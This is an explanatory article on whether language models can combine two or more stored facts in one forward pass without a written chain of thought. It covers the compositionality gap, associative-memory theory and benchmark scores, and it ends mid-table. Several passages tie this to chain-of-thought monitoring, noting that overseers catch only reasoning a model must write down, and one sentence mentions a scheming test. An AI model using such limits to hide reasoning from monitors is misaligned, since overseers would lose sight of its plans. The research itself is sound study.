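# Composing Stored Facts in Multi-Hop Recall, and the Limits of Lookup-Table Models

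## What does it mean to compose two stored facts in one forward pass?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Training stores many facts in its weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Given "The performer of Imagine is", a typical model continues with "John Lennon", and given "The spouse of John Lennon is", it continues with "Yoko Ono". Multi-hop recall means joining such facts to answer a question like "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?". Models do this fairly reliably when they can write down the intermediate name first, but they often fail when they have to answer immediately, even if they have stored both facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how a model can store A→B and B→C correctly and still miss A→C.

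On the simplest theory, a network's memory works like a lookup table, in which each key (say, a name and a relation) retrieves a value (another name). If so, a network should be able to answer a two-hop question with two lookups in a row, and it isn't obvious why networks so often fail. Either something interferes with the second lookup, or the table is a wrong or incomplete model of the memory.

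### From prompt to next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the training task as only predicting the most probable next token. Almost all current models use an architecture called the transformer to do this.

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, at each position in the text. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. At the top of the stack, the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

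x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

Here x₀ is the token's embedding, and each bracket holds what one layer added. The a terms come from attention, which moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of the question can take in information from the vector at "Imagine". The m terms come from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer that works on each position separately. Most of the stored facts seem to sit in the MLP weights, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). An "unembedding" matrix then converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from the resulting probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. A forward pass is one run through these steps, from input to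 next-token prediction.

Suppose the model is allowed to write out its reasoning on the Imagine question. Over several passes it produces "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is". The next pass receives Lennon's name as input at the bottom layer and only has to look up his spouse. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT). *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) contrasts it with the case where the model must answer "Yoko Ono" immediately. The pass that produces "Yoko" then has to do both lookups, without Lennon's name ever being written out.

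The immediate answer is harder because computation inside a pass runs in one direction. Layer 10's output can reach layer 11 and above, at the same position or later ones, but never layer 9. Writing a token is the only way to carry information from late layers back to early ones, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A pass can do a huge number of computations in parallel, but how many it can do in sequence depends on the number of layers, which in an ordinary transformer is fixed however hard the question is (96 in GPT-3).

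Brown-Cohen and colleagues also counted elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they put the longest unbroken chain of these operations at no more than 11,662 for the longest input the model accepts. Doubling the input length adds only 20 to this bound. The operations are arithmetic steps rather than lookups, and a good part of them sum long lists of numbers pair by pair, so the figure does not mean that the model could chain thousands of facts. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports a related count across open models. The length of the chain closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. A looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times within a pass, can run a much longer chain without extra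 weights.

Two lookups seem to need far fewer than 96 layers, but they have to happen in the right order. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the performer fact in layer 20 and the spouse fact in layer 10. By the time the model retrieves "John Lennon", the forward pass is already past the layer where it could have used the name to look up his spouse. A second copy of the spouse fact in a layer after the 20th would solve the problem, but it would take up extra storage.

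This matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, because they can only catch reasoning that the model has to write down. A model that cannot join two facts without writing out its reasoning probably cannot carry out a long plan that way either. Concern about unwritten reasoning grew in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts, however, that the company's chief scientist replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

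### Triples, hops and where the facts are

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat the relation as a function from subject to object, so that performer(Imagine) = John Lennon. The whole question is then spouse(performer(Imagine)), or in general

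r₂(r₁(h))

where h is the head entity, the one the question names. Each application of a function is a hop, that is, one retrieval of a fact. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unnamed result of the first hop on which the second hop depends. The notation only works if each relation gives a single answer, and Yang and colleagues accordingly keep to facts whose object is the only one or by far the best known. (The running example needs the second clause, since Lennon had an earlier wife.)

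In latent composition, a model combines stored facts inside a forward pass without writing out the bridge entity. Much of the literature calls this latent or implicit multi-hop reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with the "explicit" reasoning of a chain of thought.

Stored facts differ from facts supplied in the prompt. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt names Lula as Stevie Wonder's mother and Wonder as the singer of "Superstition", then ends with "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model can finish that sentence without first writing out the bridge, Wonder, but this is a different task from composing stored facts. Both facts are already present as tokens, so attention can reach either of them and the MLP blocks need not retrieve anything.

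Experiments give very different results for facts stored in the weights and facts given in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues invented people, marriages and birthplaces, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (trained the finished model further) on the facts in separate documents. The model then recalled every fact and could combine them with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one. When the researchers instead put such facts in the prompt, shuffled together with facts about ten unrelated sets of people and places, the untuned model answered some of the two-hop questions correctly with no written steps. They guess that attention explains the difference, since it can take in both facts at once. Whatever the reason, a model's success at combining facts in the prompt is weak evidence that it can combine facts in its weights.

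### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues measured this failure in the GPT-3 family. Their compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both underlying one-hop questions correctly. In this literature, "knowing" a fact means only answering the one-hop question correctly.

A share needs a denominator, and the sensible one is the set of questions for which the model knows both facts. A failure on a song the model has never met is no evidence about composition. Take some invented results on 1,000 two-hop questions:

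| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| One or both facts unknown | 30 | 370 | 400 |

The model fails 360 of the 600 questions for which it knows both hops, so the gap is 60%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 36%, which mixes missing knowledge with failed composition. Ordinary two-hop accuracy, 270/1,000 or 27%, also mixes the two. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) divides by the questions with every hop known, and still found a gap of 39% in the largest Llama 3 model.

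*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on twenty two-hop question chains. The model got all twenty first hops and all twenty second hops right, but only 12 of the composed questions, a gap of 40%. With a second phrasing of the same questions it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%. Twenty questions is a very small sample, but the gap evidently depends on how the questions are phrased as well as on what the model has stored. The typical mistake is to answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the model completed the first hop but not the second.

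The 30 right answers in the bottom row of the invented table cannot be compositions of two known facts, because the model failed at least one of the one-hop tests. They make up 7.5% of that row. If such answers were equally common in the top row, they would account for about 45 of the 240 apparent successes, and the true gap would be larger than 60%.

### Three ways to a right answer

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model may compose the two facts by retrieving the year and then the host. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" also occur together in a great deal of text, so training may have linked them directly, which is called a subject-object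 shortcut. Or the model may guess "United States" because those words often follow "the country of", whoever the question is about, which is called a relation-object shortcut.

Both shortcuts bypass the bridge entity and are easy to mistake for composition. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were susceptible to these shortcuts.

The Imagine question is a rather poor test, since pages about the song are likely to mention Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) screened for this by deleting parts of each question. They would drop this one if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the relation "performer" ("The spouse of Imagine is"). The screen removed 10 to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. It cannot detect whether a model saw the whole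 question and its answer in training, for instance in a list of quiz questions.

Ruling that out requires knowing the training data, which most developers keep private. Yang, Kassner and colleagues used 4.8 billion public documents as a stand-in and removed every question whose head entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also required that the model know both single facts and not write the bridge before answering. They call the proportion of remaining questions answered correctly latent composability. It is the complement of the compositionality gap, with shortcuts removed as far as possible. Only 7,232 of about 100,000 candidate questions were left, and 4,484 of those ask who won a particular prize or contest, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in a person's birth year. An average over this set therefore mostly measures how well models handle years as bridges, and years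 are far harder than countries.

Invented facts avoid the problem of the training data. No web page links Balesni and colleagues' fictional Russ to the birthplace of his fictional wife, so a model cannot have memorised the answer, and the experimenters can calculate how often guessing would succeed. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), the bridge is one of 100,000 individuals, and models that can name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday still mostly fail to give "the birthday of X's friend" for people left out of the composed training examples. However, a few rounds of fine-tuning on made-up people may not store facts the way long training on natural text does, so a failure to combine them may be an artefact of the method. Balesni and colleagues warn about this in their own results.

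Even a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the running vectors of a small Llama 3 model, layer by layer, on questions it answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared partway through the layers, before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the decoding found no trace of the director before the year appeared. The model may go straight from film to year, or it may represent the director in a form that the decoding missed.

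## How does a lookup-table memory hold facts, and what is missing when two lookups are chained?

A computer table stores each fact in its own row, and chaining two lookups in it is easy. A neural network stores its facts together in the same weight matrices, so treating this memory as a lookup table requires explaining how a matrix can act as one. The usual explanation is the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and others described in 1972 and theorists have revived as a model of factual recall in transformers. The model is simple enough that one can work out by hand what goes wrong when two lookups are chained.

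### One matrix, many facts

Each entity has two vectors of d numbers: a key code, used when the network looks the entity up, and a value code, used when the entity is the answer. In the purest version, the codes are random vectors of length 1 that stay fixed while the memory stores facts. The dot product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how much they overlap. A code has an overlap of 1 with itself, while two different random codes overlap by roughly 1/√d, positive or negative, or about 0.03 when d is 1,000. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 vectors at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

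Write k(x) for the key code of entity x, v(x) for its value code, and f(x) for the entity that the memory should return when asked about x. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, put all the facts into a single d × d matrix:

W = Σₓ v(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ

Each term in the sum is an outer product, a d × d grid in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value code times the j-th number of the key code. Multiplying this grid by a query vector q gives back the value code, scaled by the overlap between the query and the key:

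v(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ q = (k(x)·q) v(f(x))

Every stored fact therefore responds to every query, in proportion to how much the query resembles its key. If the query is the key code of some entity a, the memory returns

W k(a) = v(f(a)) + Σ (k(x)·k(a)) v(f(x)), summed over all x other than a.

The first part is the right value at full strength. The rest is cross-talk from all the other values, each at a strength of about 0.03. The result never exactly equals a stored code, so the memory needs a decoding rule, which picks the entity whose value code has the largest dot product with the result. A transformer does much the same at the end of a forward pass, when it scores every token in the vocabulary.

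Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, spell out what makes this a pure lookup model. The codes are arbitrary labels. Nothing in the vectors for John Lennon and Yoko Ono reveals that they were married, and only W holds that fact. (Their own thesis is that trained networks often depart from this and let the arrangement of the vectors carry the relations.)

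### Keys made of an entity and a relation

Lennon has a spouse and a mother, so the key has to include the relation as well as the entity. The easiest way to combine them is to add their codes, since attention already adds up vectors from different positions in the text. With a purely linear memory, however, this fails in a case that matters for composition. W applied to a sum is the sum of W applied to the parts, so the entity and the relation can only contribute separately to each answer's score. "Lennon" raises the score of everyone who is an answer to some question about Lennon, including Yoko Ono and his mother Julia. "Spouse" raises the score of everyone who is somebody's spouse. Julia was married to Lennon's father, so this also includes both women, and they tie.

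Nichani and colleagues avoid ties in their attention-only construction by assuming that different relations never share answers, as with the presidents and capitals of countries. The entity and the relation then have exactly one answer in common, which gets two votes. But relations that people chain, such as "performer", "spouse" and "mother", mostly return the same kind of answer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption and let any entity be the answer to any relation, which they point out is a harder problem.

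Multiplying the codes separates keys better than adding them. Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory*, build each key as a tensor product, the list of all products of one number from the first code with one number from the second. The overlap of two keys is then the overlap of their first codes times the overlap of their second codes. (Lennon, spouse) and (Lennon, mother) therefore overlap by about 1 × 0.03, whereas keys made by addition would overlap by half their squared length. However, a product key has d² entries instead of d.

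An MLP gets a similar effect from an ordinary sum. Its hidden units apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, and in the proof by Nichani and colleagues this produces terms that multiply a power of the entity overlap by a power of the relation overlap. So even a single lookup of a relational fact generally needs something beyond one linear matrix. To keep the arithmetic simple, I leave out relations below, so each key is one random code and each fact links one entity to another.

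### How many facts fit

With codes at exact right angles, the matrix could hold only d facts. Random codes allow far more, because decoding works despite considerable cross-talk as long as the right value scores higher than every other value. Nichani and colleagues proved that the plain sum of outer products gives the correct value for all N keys, with high probability, once d² exceeds N times a power of log N. When they trained matrices of different sizes by gradient descent, the d² required grew roughly in proportion to N log N. The matrix has d² parameters, so the number of facts it can hold grows in proportion to the number of parameters, up to a logarithmic factor.

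Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for large N the best possible matrix needs d² = 2N ln N to store N facts, and that the plain sum works reliably when d² is above 8N ln N. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit for the best matrix in parallel, using methods from statistical physics. For d = 1,000, the formulas give a capacity of about 46,000 facts for the best matrix and 13,000 for the plain sum, though they are exact only in the limit of very large memories.

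The logarithm appears because the right answer must score higher than all N wrong answers. A typical wrong answer scores around √N/d by chance, and the highest-scoring one scores about √(2 ln N) times as much. Setting that highest score equal to the right answer's score of 1 gives d² = 2N ln N.

These results assume that no two keys share a value. Many facts violate this assumption. For example, thousands of people were born in the same city. The small overlaps of all those keys then add up on one value, and Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory can fall as low as d.

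They proved that an MLP with m hidden units, which has 2md parameters, can store N facts once md exceeds N times a power of log N. They then combined attention and an MLP in a one-layer transformer and trained it on invented facts about many subjects and relations. The number of facts it could recall with at least 99% accuracy again grew linearly with the total number of parameters. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that the MLP can also be rewritten as an outer-product memory, whose keys have first passed through the hidden units. Their own construction stores on the order of P/log P facts in P parameters, the best rate information theory allows.

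A memory can be well within its capacity, return every fact correctly, and still fail when the result of one lookup is the input to the next, so capacity alone doesn't explain failures of composition.

### Two lookups on paper

Start with three entities a, b and c, and give each of them one code that serves as both key and value: a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0, 0, 1). The memory should store a→b and b→c. The sum of outer products, b aᵀ + c bᵀ, is the matrix with rows

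(0, 0, 0)
(1, 0, 0)
(0, 1, 0)

Multiplying it by a gives (0, 1, 0), which is b. Multiplying it by b gives (0, 0, 1), which is c. So W W a = c, and the memory has composed two facts although nobody ever stored a→c. The same holds for any number of facts as long as the codes are shared and exactly at right angles, because then

W² = Σₓ k(f(f(x))) k(x)ᵀ

which is exactly the memory one would build to store all the two-hop answers. In the terms of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, W is the adjacency matrix of a graph of facts (a grid that marks which entities have a link), and squaring an adjacency matrix gives the two-step links.

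Now give the entities separate key and value codes. The first lookup returns v(b), the value code of b. The fact b→c, however, sits under k(b), and two unrelated random codes hardly overlap. The second lookup gives

W v(b) = Σₓ (k(x)·v(b)) v(f(x))

in which every coefficient is about 0.03, including the one in front of v(c). The right answer has no advantage over the rest. The memory holds both facts perfectly and could report b as the answer to the first question, but it cannot use b as the next question.

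The missing piece is a converter that turns each entity's value code into its key code. One could build it as another outer-product memory, C = Σₓ k(x) v(x)ᵀ, and compute W C W k(a). With random codes, C has to store a separate association for every possible bridge entity, so it takes up about as much room as W. If each value code were instead the same rotation of its entity's key code, a single rotation matrix would convert them all exactly, however many entities there were.

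Small trained transformers seem to have this problem. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on single facts of the form (a, r₁)→b and (b, r₂)→c. They took the internal vector the model formed after reading a and r₁, and inserted it where the model would normally read b in (b, r₂). The model should have produced c if it treated this vector as equivalent to the input b, but it failed completely on facts it had only seen singly.

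Adding identity examples, which map b to b, made two-hop answers possible. This is consistent with a missing converter but is not clear evidence for one, because Lin and colleagues found that in a simplified one-layer version of the model, the extra examples led to a direct association from a to c, with no second lookup. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Feature Resemblance* that two-hop inference in a similarly simplified transformer fails without the identity examples, because the first hop's output code stays almost at right angles to the code the second hop needs as input.

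### The noise in a second lookup

Even if the codes are shared, so there is nothing to convert, applying W twice is not enough for random codes in a well-filled memory. An example is a memory with N = 10,000 facts and d = 1,000, in which every entity points to exactly one other. These values are within the safe range even for the plain sum.

In the first lookup, the right answer b scores about 1. The cross-talk is a sum of roughly 10,000 codes, each with a random coefficient whose square averages 1/d, or 0.001. These terms are nearly independent, so their squared lengths roughly add, giving the cross-talk a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The returned vector is therefore mostly noise, with cross-talk more than three times as long as the signal. The lookup still works because the cross-talk is spread over 1,000 dimensions, and only about a thousandth of its squared length lies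 along any given competitor's code. Each competitor's score therefore has a variance of 10/1,000 = 0.01, or a typical size of 0.1. Two smaller contributions to the variance, of 1/d each, raise the typical size to 0.11. The largest of 10,000 such random scores is about 0.4, well below b's score.

The second lookup feeds the returned vector straight back into W. The part of it that is b retrieves c at a strength of about 1. But the query now overlaps with the wrong keys by 0.11 instead of 0.03, because those overlaps are the scores that the competitors got in the first lookup. The squared length of the new cross-talk is about 10,000 × 0.012 = 120. The share along any one competitor's code is 0.12, and adding the competitor's own direct overlap of 0.012 gives a variance of about 0.13, or a typical score of 0.36. The largest of 10,000 such scores is about 1.4, well above c's expected score of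 about 1.

| Vector multiplied by W | Expected score of the right answer | Typical score of a competitor | Largest of 10,000 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of a | 1 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| Raw result of the first lookup | 1 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Clean code of b | 1 | 0.11 | 0.4 |

The score of c also fluctuates, so c sometimes comes first by luck, on about one question in seven if the scores behave like independent normal variables. More often c ranks around thirtieth out of 10,000, so the information isn't lost. Barnfield and colleagues study this weaker kind of success, in which the right value only has to rank near the top, and suggest that it can be enough for an intermediate step that later layers refine.

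The last row of the table shows the repair, which replaces the noisy vector with the stored code that best matches it before the second lookup. The second lookup is then no harder than the first. Researchers on vector symbolic architectures, which compute with random codes of this kind, call this step clean-up, a term that *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) traces to Tony Plate in 1991. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) describes the most basic form, which compares the noisy vector with every code in the codebook by dot product and returns the closest.

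Clean-up can match a vague vector to the wrong entity and replace it with that entity's precise code. Even with clean-up, accuracy can fall as chains get longer. In *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026), a model predicts a sequence of states and replaces its predictions with the nearest state codes. Its accuracy was 61.4% over 20 steps and 38.6% over 100.

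A lightly loaded memory doesn't need clean-up. With 2,000 facts in the same matrix, a competitor's typical score after two raw lookups is 0.11 and the largest is about 0.4, so c still scores highest. In general, the variance of a competitor's score is roughly N/d² after one raw lookup and N²/d³ after two. Ignoring logarithms, the number of facts the memory can hold therefore grows as about d² if it only has to support single lookups, but as about d^1.5 if it has to support two chained ones. As the memory fills up, two-step recall becomes unreliable long before single-fact recall does.

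A trained matrix may not chain lookups better than the plain sum, even though the best matrix holds more than three times as many facts. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix gains its capacity by lifting each right score only just above the strongest competitors. That is enough to identify b, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the returned vector has little noise. Garcia and colleagues found a related problem with single lookups when they inserted a fact-storing MLP into a small frozen transformer, where attention supplied slightly noisy queries. Given a clean key, the MLP could return every fact as soon as each right answer beat its competitors by any margin, but the transformer as a whole became accurate only when that margin was comfortably above zero. The output of a first lookup in the example above is a far noisier query than the ones in their transformer.

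### Three requirements that the pure model leaves open

To chain two lookups, a system must access the memory a second time. Between the lookups, it must also convert value codes into key codes and clean up the result. The pure lookup-table model doesn't specify how to do any of this. A transformer has parts that could do each step, though some steps would take more resources than others.

To do a second lookup, the network must either run the same layer again, as a looped transformer does, or keep another copy of the facts in a later layer. Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly construct a network of the second kind. It answers k-hop questions with k layers, and the MLP in every layer holds the entire table of entities and relations. In each layer, attention fetches the next relation and the MLP looks up the next entity. For 10,000 entities and 10 relations, each layer needs on the order of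 100,000 hidden units. This design is wasteful, but some evidence suggests that trained models do store facts twice.

Schlag and colleagues built the alternative, in which one memory serves for every hop. Their network writes facts into an outer-product memory while it reads a story. To answer a question it reads from the memory several times, and each retrieved value becomes half of the next key:

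nᵢ = LN(F (nᵢ₋₁ ⊗ rᵢ))

F is the memory, nᵢ is the result of the i-th read, rᵢ is a vector that acts as the relation, and LN rescales the result to a standard size. The network correctly answered 96.75% of questions about a continuous stream of short stories, compared with 87.66% for a transformer with about fifteen times as many weights. So chained lookups in a table of outer products can work. But the conditions were favourable. The memory held facts from the recent text rather than a whole training set, and training shaped the codes and the chain of reads together, which favoured values that could also be used as keys.

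Conversion is easy when a simple linear map connects the two sets of codes. An attention head's matrices can apply such a map while moving a vector from one position to another. When the codes are unrelated, the network needs the large converter described above, which adds another round of noise if it is linear. In the example with 10,000 facts, W C W would give a typical competitor a score of about 1.2, and many competitors would outscore the right answer. The network could avoid the conversion by storing a second copy of the facts, with b→c filed under the value code of b. But training on single facts doesn't encourage this, because a sentence like "The spouse of John Lennon is" always presents Lennon through his input code.

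A linear memory cannot meet the clean-up requirement by itself. Ten thousand codes span all 1,000 dimensions, so there is no separate noise direction for a matrix to remove. Rescaling the vector, as layer normalization does, shrinks signal and noise alike and leaves the ranking in the next lookup unchanged. Attention has a suitable nonlinear step, the softmax, which can pick out the best match and suppress the rest. But the softmax selects among vectors at positions in the text, and the bridge entity of a latent two-hop question does not appear in the text.

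The remaining option is the MLP. Suppose it has one hidden unit per entity, which fires only if the incoming vector overlaps with that entity's value code by more than 0.6. In the example, b overlaps by about 1 and the strongest competitor by 0.4, so only b's unit fires. That unit can then output a clean key code for b, which also completes the conversion from value code to key code. It could even output c directly, in which case the MLP is itself the second copy of the facts. This takes 10,000 units with 2,000 weights each, or 20 million weights, compared with 1 million in the memory. Gentler nonlinearities need fewer weights but only partly suppress the competitors. The construction by Garcia and colleagues in effect squares the overlaps, and an exact square would reduce an unwanted overlap of 0.11 to about 0.01 while leaving an overlap of 1 unchanged. With a limited number of hidden units,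 though, the network can only approximate the square, and the approximation adds noise.

A written chain of thought supplies all three. Choosing the token "Lennon" removes the noise from the vector, the embedding converts the name into an input code, and the next forward pass provides the second lookup.

Even if a transformer has room for all of these parts, training may not find them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that a chain of pure lookups is very hard to learn from its final answer alone, because nearly all wrong combinations of steps score equally badly and gradient descent has no direction to follow. They expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with the number of hops. In their tests, models with frozen codes failed to learn such chains. Two hops are the easiest case, so these findings leave open how often real models manage them.

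## How well do language models answer multi-hop questions without writing the steps?

The best models of 2026 can often combine two stored facts without writing the steps, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can sometimes follow chains of four or five facts. In 2024, the best models correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions on the most carefully screened test. Most of these results concern facts learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Scores differ so widely between tests that a score means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose and marked the questions.

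### Countries and years

SOCRATES is a dataset of 7,232 questions that Yang, Kassner and colleagues screened for shortcuts. They dropped questions whose head entity and answer shared a document, and questions with a second route to the same answer. Their own Johansson example fails the second test because the United States is also her country of birth. They also dropped questions that give away the bridge, such as those about the country of the University of Washington. During testing, they excluded a model's correct answers if it could still give them with the head entity blanked out, much as Biran and colleagues had done.

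The study covered 41 models. On questions for which it knew both facts, GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly with a chain of thought and 7.6% without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score without one, 8.4%. Accuracy without a chain of thought varied greatly with the kind of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. Only 166 questions in the dataset have a country as the bridge, while 6,975 have a year.

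Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. The pure lookup-table model doesn't explain the difference, since it gives every entity an arbitrary code. But if trained models give neighbouring years similar codes, a noisy "1984" would also partly match the keys for 1983 and 1985, making the second lookup less reliable. SOCRATES doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

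The average score was about three times as high on a second dataset that had nearly the same mix of question types but was not screened for shortcuts. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B, a small model whose complete training data is public, so that they could be certain the head entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 questions, OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. So a model can learn to compose facts from pretraining even if they never appeared together, but a model of this size seldom does.

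### Chains that run through numbers

A later n-hop test extends the measurements to longer chains and newer models. Each chain starts with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. The next hop might use that number to identify an element by its atomic number, a US state by its place in the order of joining the union, or the winner of a certain award in the year 1900 plus the number. A third hop might go from the state to its motto or from the winner to their day of birth. For example, a model might have to give the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining equals titanium's atomic number. The model must go from titanium to 22, from 22 to Alabama, and from Alabama to its motto.

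To limit guessing, the test's author chose question types with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The same holds for the intermediate results. The hops connect largely unrelated subjects, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the link from the first entity to the answer. The author also avoided phrases that practically name the bridge. For example, "the 17th US president" appears so often with the name Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, turning a two-hop question into a one-hop question. As a check on the facts, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the composed questions when it could write out its reasoning.

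With no written reasoning, the scores were much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model in the test was at or near chance on four hops, and GPT-4's score on three hops is also consistent with guessing. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. But Gemini's 60% is impressive because all the chains run through numbers. Some of the questions, such as who won a Nobel Prize in a certain year, also closely resemble questions in SOCRATES on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 6%.

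Gemini's scores also suggest that something cuts off the longer chains, because a constant error rate per hop doesn't fit the results. If the first hop always worked and each further hop worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, the model would answer 36% of three-hop questions and about 22% of four-hop questions. It actually answered 34% of the three-hop questions but was near chance on the four-hop ones.

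A companion experiment suggests that whether lookups must happen in sequence matters more than how many there are. When the task was to add two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. A model can look up both facts in parallel and then add them. When the task was to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which requires another lookup after the addition, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. The second set of questions didn't use atomic numbers as addends, but this can't explain the drop, because sums with and without them were about equally hard.

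### Counting to 300 before answering

The Gemini and Opus 4 scores in the table come from prompts that add filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the model's answer. Without these tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score falls from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three. Opus 4's score falls from 31% to 17% on two hops and from 7% to 5% on three. Repeating the question several times in the prompt helps about as much as adding the numbers.

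Filler tokens are written by the experimenter, are the same for every question, and contain nothing about the bridge entity, so they are not a chain of thought. But the network computes a vector at each of the extra positions, and the last position can draw on all of these vectors through attention. This still happens in one forward pass with the usual number of layers, so filler allows more parallel computation but hardly any more sequential steps. It can't help if the model produces the bridge entity in layer 20 and stores the second fact only in layer 10. In other cases, it might help by letting the network attempt the first lookup at many positions and average out some of the noise, though the n-hop test measures only answers and can't confirm this.

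Astra also benefits from filler on some tasks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a follow-up to the study *Think Fast*, counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. But counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a numerical test of strategic scheming.

The Gemini 3 Pro results are uncertain because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning. To get answers without reasoning, the n-hop test started each reply for the model, put twenty worked examples in the prompt, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many companies' models. If Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to return the reasoning, the scores are too high. The author puts the chance of a serious overestimate at a bit less than 10%. Gemini was limited to 20 tokens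 per reply and still scored near chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped. The unusual set-up may instead have confused the model and made its scores too low.

### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

In September 2026, Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. He told both models to give the final answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model. He wrote many of the questions himself, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training.

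Four of the prompts form a ladder. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's airport. The other three describe Belgrade in increasingly roundabout ways:

| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Tries per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
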